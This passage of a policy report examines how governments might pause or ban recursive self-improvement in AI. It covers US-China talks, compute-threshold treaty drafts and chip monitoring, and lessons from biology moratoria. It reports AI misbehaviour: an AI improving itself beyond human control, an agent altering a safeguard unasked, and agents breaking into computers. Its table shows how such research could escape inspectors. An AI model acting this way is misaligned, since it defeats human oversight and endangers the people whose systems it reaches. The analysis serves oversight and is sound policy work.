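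The model leaves out a lot. Real developers move step by step and have no single button to press, although Conitzer notes that governments could create something like one by defining a clear red line. The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows *r*. At the FAR.AI meeting, Conitzer's working group tried to list the conditions under which RSI would make sense. Its suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to making sure that an AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members had completely different outcomes in mind. Two rival governments may find it even harder than these few specialists did to agree on what they are afraid of.

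### How far ahead the United States is

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, they expect the next closest country would need a couple of years. These are rough estimates from late 2025.

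Others give no number. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, wrote in May that Chinese models would probably soon match models such as Claude Mythos at finding security holes. Bessent says China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. These views can all be right, since Chinese models can be months behind while Chinese chip factories are years behind. The chips would matter more if self-improvement came to depend on running huge numbers of AI systems as researchers.

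A six-month lead gives American developers some room to slow down, but not much to stop alone. A complete halt would use up the lead in six months. Adding a 60-day waiting period to a 120-day development cycle would instead cut their speed by a third, if no other work could fill the wait. If Chinese developers advanced at the old American pace, they would gain one month in every three and catch up after 18 months. They might take longer if they depend partly on copying American advances. The lead would shrink throughout, but a president could use those 18 months to negotiate.

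Limits on chip exports could extend the US lead over China. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened them again, including for Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. But China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the limits give China a reason to build a separate chip industry, which foreign inspectors would find harder to track. The limits may therefore make a joint slowdown with China harder, even though they make it safer for the United States to slow down alone.

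### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, where he called for safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026).

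After the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Beijing described it as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a channel for reporting incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying that China "respects the US side's wording".

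In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the talks would lead the US and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and let either side warn the other quickly about a serious incident, as reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He added that nobody should have illusions about the countries' differences and that competition would continue, according to etnet's *中美已就AI設立新對話機制* (2026).

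Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Trump said both leaders want regulations on AI, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In September he had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The next round of the US-China AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The two presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

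None of these agreements limits self-improvement. In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That principle could justify a ban on full RSI, but a company could also claim to meet it by having a manager sign off on each new model. Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government by joining the 2024 call to forbid any AI from improving itself without explicit human approval.

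The incident channel could still be useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that it would probably cover an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. He said each government would first need a domestic system that requires its big AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal requirement for frontier developers, although California has a narrower one. The absence of a federal law makes it harder to deal with China, even though people often cite fear of China as a reason not to pass one.

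McGuire thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship currently allows. A government also learns about research through a warning channel only after the research has gone wrong.

### Britain's line in the sand

On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point at which it could build itself without human control. He was relying on a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's judgement that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The institute also believes, though it is "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee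 it.

Burnham has committed to putting AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he aims for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the compact: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves good purposes such as medicine. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit and offer its expertise to other countries.

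Burnham didn't propose a pause, a ban or a British law on self-improving AI. The one bill he promised to pass concerns the security of essential services such as energy and health. The compact might also come late, since leaders would sign it in November 2027, and he said the world couldn't wait until then to act.

Britain could help in a less ambitious way, as an experienced third party that proposes common tests. The United States and China would each be reluctant to trust tests run by the other. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes that the British institute has about eight times the annual budget of its American equivalent. But Britain is an American ally, and Beijing may not regard it as neutral.

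### Treaties that would stop both sides

Ro Khanna, who supports the Sanders–Casar bill, also wants a treaty with China that bans RSI in both countries. In September he told NBC that the treaty should be "enforceable and verifiable" and should include some monitoring of frontier labs, IANS reported. American and Chinese technologists would first work out common safeguards. He thinks Beijing would agree because it doesn't want to lose control of AI either, and because RSI is a bigger risk to a closed society.

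Khanna is betting that Chinese leaders already believe they are in the situation the second table describes. This is plausible, since a government that works so hard to control what its citizens read is unlikely to want an AI it can't control. But it might trust its own ability to keep an AI in check, which would put it in the first table instead. Khanna also hasn't said how inspectors would recognise RSI. American companies that hesitate to show outside evaluators everything would be far more reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors.

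Scher and colleagues offer a much more detailed draft. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that halts progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people go on using existing AI. The agreement sorts training runs by the number of computing operations they need:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and would have to accept monitoring.
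- Below 10²², there would be no restrictions on the size of a run.

The draft's upper limit on computing is strict. It is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much as the draft would allow.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the world's AI chips are. Governments would look for them using sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, whistleblowers and signs of unusual electricity use, and could demand to inspect a suspicious site. New chips would be easier to track because only a few companies can make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

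An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and real training runs might achieve half of that. At that rate, 16 hidden chips would take about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and four years to perform 10²⁴. Someone hiding a small cluster could therefore reach the middle band fairly easily, but would need many more chips to build anything near the frontier.

Inspectors at the monitored sites would have physical access to the chips and would first determine whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could eventually do much of this work, reducing the number of visits. If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project.

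Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create powers that a government could abuse. They also concede that there isn't the political will for it, and suggest starting with transparency and small confidence-building steps, of which the incident channel is at most one.

### What the chips would not show

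Chip monitoring suits a ban on large training runs much better than a ban on self-improvement. If inspectors could tell training from ordinary use but couldn't read the work itself, they would see roughly this:

| Activity | What the inspectors would see |
|---|---|
| A frontier training run | Thousands of chips training for weeks |
| Thousands of AI agents designing a better training method | Heavy use of an existing model |
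| An agent rewriting its own tools, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine | A little use of an existing model |
| Small tests of a new algorithm on 16 chips | Nothing, if the chips are outside a monitored site |

The agents in the second row could be doing most of the work of RSI and look just like a popular chatbot. Inspectors might catch the developer when it trained the successor, but the research would be finished by then. Scher and colleagues accept that once an AI can automate much of AI research, a government has to control the use of models as well as their training. Their draft concentrates on training because they hoped to stop before that point. OpenAI announced its automated "research intern" less than a year after the draft came out, so there may not be much time left to do that.

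Better algorithms also weaken the limits. If algorithms keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, 5 or 6 chips could do after one year what 16 can do now, and a single chip would be enough after three. Sudden advances weaken the limits faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone matched about two years of ordinary progress. They therefore want to ban some research on algorithms too, but still allow narrow uses of AI such as self-driving cars.

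Governments would have to watch people to check that they were following that ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for intelligence agencies to track, and they suggest interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors would also examine the approved training runs in the middle band. If a run used a method that wasn't on an approved list, somebody had probably been doing forbidden research.

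Relying on insiders to reveal secret research might work reasonably well while the research depends on human experts, because a large project needs many of them and any one could talk. It would work less well as AI takes over the research. A government that needed only a few dozen loyal staff, with AI agents doing the rest, would have far fewer people who might reveal the project.

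## What earlier research moratoria achieved

Scientists have halted dangerous research before, though not often, and people on both sides of the AI debate cite the results. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, a lightly researched post, lists at least two cases in which scientists called for a moratorium on their own research until a meeting could sort out the issues, and several other possible cases. The famous examples tend to have worked well or failed dramatically, so they may not be typical.

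The four most useful cases come from biology:

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function viruses | Heritable genome editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who called the halt | Eleven scientists, 1974 | The US government, 2014 | Scientists and ethicists, 2015 | 38 scientists, 2024 |
| What stopped | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | New federal money for making three kinds of virus more dangerous | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Attempts to build a mirror-image organism |
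| Condition for resuming | Better knowledge of the hazards, or a way to contain them | A new federal policy | Safety and broad public agreement | Compelling evidence that the danger isn't extraordinary |
| How long it lasted | About seven months for most of the work | 38 months | Continues, with one known breach | Continues |
| What followed | Federal guidelines | Review before funding, then a funding ban in 2026 | A prison sentence and a new Chinese law | A US funding ban |

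### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

Recombinant DNA joins genes from different species. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours. A colleague worried that the recombinant DNA might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't rule this out, so he put the experiments on hold. Other researchers were asking for plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria, and according to TIME's *Doomsday* some of them planned the type of experiment Berg had put on hold.

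In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself. The halt would last until scientists understood the hazards better or could stop the molecules from spreading. Berg and his colleagues didn't ask anyone to give up recombinant research in general, and they admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

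Many scientists protested the voluntary moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed it. The field was small and scientists built their careers on published results, so nobody had much to gain from a secret experiment.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, to restart most of the paused work. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. The safest experiments needed little more than lab coats and a ban on eating, while the riskiest permitted ones needed airlocks, showers and treated exhaust air. A few experiments,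 such as those with toxin genes, stayed off limits.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in July 1976. Some experiments required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Ten litres of dense culture can hold roughly 10 trillion bacteria, so about 100,000 might still survive a spill. Scale therefore mattered too, and the Asilomar statement had already deferred cultures of more than ten litres if their products might be harmful. Self-improving AI has no equivalent of the weakened bacterium, because a stolen or escaped model can run just as well on someone else's computers.

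Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA and passed none. NIH could enforce its guidelines anyway, because it paid for most of the work and could withhold the money. Within a few years researchers found that the dangers were minimal, and NIH could relax the rules. Biologists had lost about seven months on some experiments and gained a common set of rules and a good deal of public trust. This shows that a short, narrow moratorium can do little harm to research, but not that it can prevent a catastrophe, because the experiments would probably not have caused one.

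Historians and social scientists have been less impressed by Asilomar than biologists have. Hurlbut argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually bred distrust. GMWatch (2025), which campaigns against genetically modified food, quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who objected that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". It discussed laboratory safety but not whether anyone should alter human genes. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies science policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Asilomar may have made scientists worse at considering the wider world's concerns, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025).

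Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the scientists as performing responsibility by publicly announcing their own restraint before anyone outside could impose it. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is similar in this respect. A company that announces a limit first also gets to define it, though that doesn't make the limit insincere.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel let the work proceed with extra safeguards, which the city then wrote into law. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so consulting the public evidently didn't drive the research away.

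### The pause on gain-of-function research

In 2012 two groups of gain-of-function researchers made headlines by altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. Akst recalls in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that this prompted a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air.

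The U.S. Government (2014) said in its statement that the pause would end once it had adopted a new policy, which it aimed to do in less than a year. The pause lasted until 19 December 2017, more than three times as long. NIH initially identified 18 projects that might be affected, according to answers that the U.S. Government (2014) published in November. Only part of the pause was mandatory. Work under contract had to stop, but scientists with existing grants only had to consider a voluntary pause, and agency heads could make exceptions for urgent work. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that Francis Collins, then the head of NIH, said the agency had kept funding some gain-of-function experiments throughout.

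Under the new policy, a panel would review certain experiments before the government funded them. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) explains that the policy covered experiments that would enhance a pathogen likely both to spread uncontrollably and to cause serious disease. Experts who had taken part in the discussions welcomed the policy, but some said it left important matters open, such as how to publish dangerous results, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. Longstanding critics still doubted that the research was worth the risk.

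The same thing has happened again since 2025. A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, an executive order required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, but they took 441 days. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason to miss the deadline.

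The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. An independent body will review borderline projects, but that work stays suspended until the review system exists and agencies have issued guidance. The policy gave agencies 180 days to issue the guidance, so it would be due in mid-January 2027.

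Both pauses therefore ran to more than three times their planned length, even though existing agencies with experienced staff were writing the rules. That is a bad sign for a pause on AI that ends only when Congress has created a new department and the department is ready. At Asilomar, the people who wanted to get back to work wrote the recommendations themselves, and they finished in months. Virologists also wanted the 2014 pause to end, but they couldn't make the government hurry. AI companies have far more money for lobbying and might succeed.

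The American Society for Microbiology complains that the new policy's line between "dangerous" and "potentially dangerous" research is ambiguous, while the penalties are high. It also thinks the ban will leave the country less prepared for epidemics. The Sanders–Casar bill combines broad wording with even heavier penalties.

One of the policy's rules would suit self-improving AI well. Scientists whose experiment unexpectedly turns out to be dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A law could similarly require a developer to stop when an agent changes a safeguard without being asked to. Nobody would have to predict which experiments will go wrong, though the developer would still have to notice the change.

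### Edited embryos

CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, made it practical to edit human embryos so that the changes would pass to later generations. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts that Berg helped organise a 2015 meeting on this, in the style of Asilomar but with more attention to ethics. The participants strongly discouraged anyone from trying such editing in patients. That December, an international summit concluded that it would be irresponsible to proceed until the safety problems were solved and there was broad agreement in society. Scientists could still edit embryos in the laboratory, as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy.

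In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Some foreign scientists had known of his plans, but the public found out only after the twins' birth. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China then amended its criminal law to make implanting an edited embryo a specific offence from March 2021.

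The 2015 statements had nobody to enforce them, and "broad agreement in society" is hard to recognise. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, proposed a firmer approach in *Nature*, starting with a fixed period of perhaps five years with no edited pregnancies. After that, a country could allow a particular use only if it had given public notice, consulted other countries and found broad agreement at home. The proposal did not lead to a binding worldwide ban.

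One known breach in more than a decade is a fairly good record for a technique that many laboratories could attempt. The restraint and the later threat of prison probably deterred others. But the punishment couldn't undo the edits, which the children may pass on. If a single breach could cause a loss of control over AI, the same record would not be nearly good enough.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things have a "handedness", like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, while DNA has a right-handed form. A mirror bacterium would reverse this. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses that normally limit bacteria couldn't infect it. It might then spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants.

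Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells themselves. They thought nobody could build one for at least a decade, but they asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Chemists could go on making individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting medicines.

A 2025 summit called the Spirit of Asilomar discussed mirror life, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar*. In July 2026, the U.S. Government included "creation of mirror organisms" in its ban on funding, only 19 months after the warning and probably years before anyone could have made one.

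Mirror life is the best example of a rule made before the technology existed, but it was an easy case because few scientists and hardly any companies depended on building a whole mirror organism. The American rule covers only federally funded research, and according to a footnote, stopping everyone would take a new statute. The restraint is also untested, because nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium.

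### Does the comparison work for AI?

Researchers worried about AI took an early interest in these cases. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a study by Katja Grace, who interviewed Berg and others to find out whether the usual story of Asilomar was true and what it might teach people preparing for AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found six cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI development. Self-governance was more likely when the risks were salient, the field was small and the government looked ready to step in. Support from respected scientists and from gatekeepers such as journals also helped.

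Frontier AI meets several of these conditions. Only a few companies build the most capable models, the incidents of 2026 drew attention to the risks, and Hinton and Bengio are among the most respected scientists. But four other features matter at least as much. Some of the entries below are rough judgements.

| | Who pays | How many groups could do it | How a breach would come to light | Money at the end |
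|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Mostly government | Few, but growing | Publication | Large, but years away |
| Gain-of-function viruses | Mostly government | Specialised laboratories | Publication or an escape | Little |
| Heritable genome editing | Governments and private backers | Many laboratories and clinics | A birth, if somebody talks | Uncertain |
| Mirror life | Governments and charities | None yet | Publication or an escape | Little |
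| Self-improvement at frontier developers | The companies | Perhaps five to ten in the US | A whistleblower, an evaluator or an accident | Enormous |
| Small self-adapting systems | Almost anyone | Thousands | Publication, if the researchers choose | Varies |

The biggest difference between the earlier moratoria and a pause on self-improving AI is who funds the research. NIH could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withdraw funding, and the US government paused some virus research in 2014 by withholding funds, without a new law. Neither method works on a company that pays for its own research. The nearest equivalent for AI is control over chips, though chip monitoring has gaps.

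Commercial incentives matter too. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer signed the 1974 letter and later received the first biotechnology patent, so the field was commercially valuable. But the industry barely existed at the time, and the signatories had no investors waiting for results. Berg wrote in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, it will "simply be too late" for this kind of self-governance. In 2000, participants at a meeting that reunited many of the original organisers had already agreed that the model no longer suited biotechnology, partly for this reason.

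Secrecy makes a voluntary halt even harder to trust. A biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium would have had to publish the result to get credit for it. An AI company can profit from a faster development process without describing it, so its rivals wouldn't know whether it had honored the halt.

The one attempt so far at an AI moratorium was an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, which called for developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer stopped. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA had only 11 signers, but they were leading scientists in the field, and some were giving up their own experiments. The July 2026 statement by AI company employees was more like the 1974 letter, but it didn't call for a halt.

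Blue and Hogan reject Asilomar as a model for AI. They argue that publicly funded scientists led the original meeting and discussed laboratory hazards they understood, whereas wealthy people with a financial stake in AI shaped the institute's later principles for the technology. They also think that warnings of distant catastrophe distract from present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. The break-ins of 2026 make loss of control look less distant than it did when they wrote. Their objection about who sets the rules is stronger, because it holds however large the danger is. It favors legislation over letting AI companies write their own limits, though Blue and Hogan would want that legislation to cover much more than self-improvement.

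Gain-of-function research, Tegmark's comparison, is the closest parallel to self-improving AI as it exists today. Both fields carry the danger of an escape, but the same work may also help protect people, as when virologists look for mutations to monitor or automated researchers make a model safer. The comparison fails mainly because the government paid for most of the virus research and few people expected to get rich from it. A pause on self-improving AI would need a statute from the start and would meet much stronger resistance.

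Mirror life is a better comparison for full RSI, because neither exists yet. The scientists who warned about mirror life could oppose building a mirror organism and still let the related chemistry continue, because a whole organism is so different from a single molecule. AI research has no such clear stopping point, because developers approach full RSI by handing one research task after another to AI, and each step is useful and profitable by itself.
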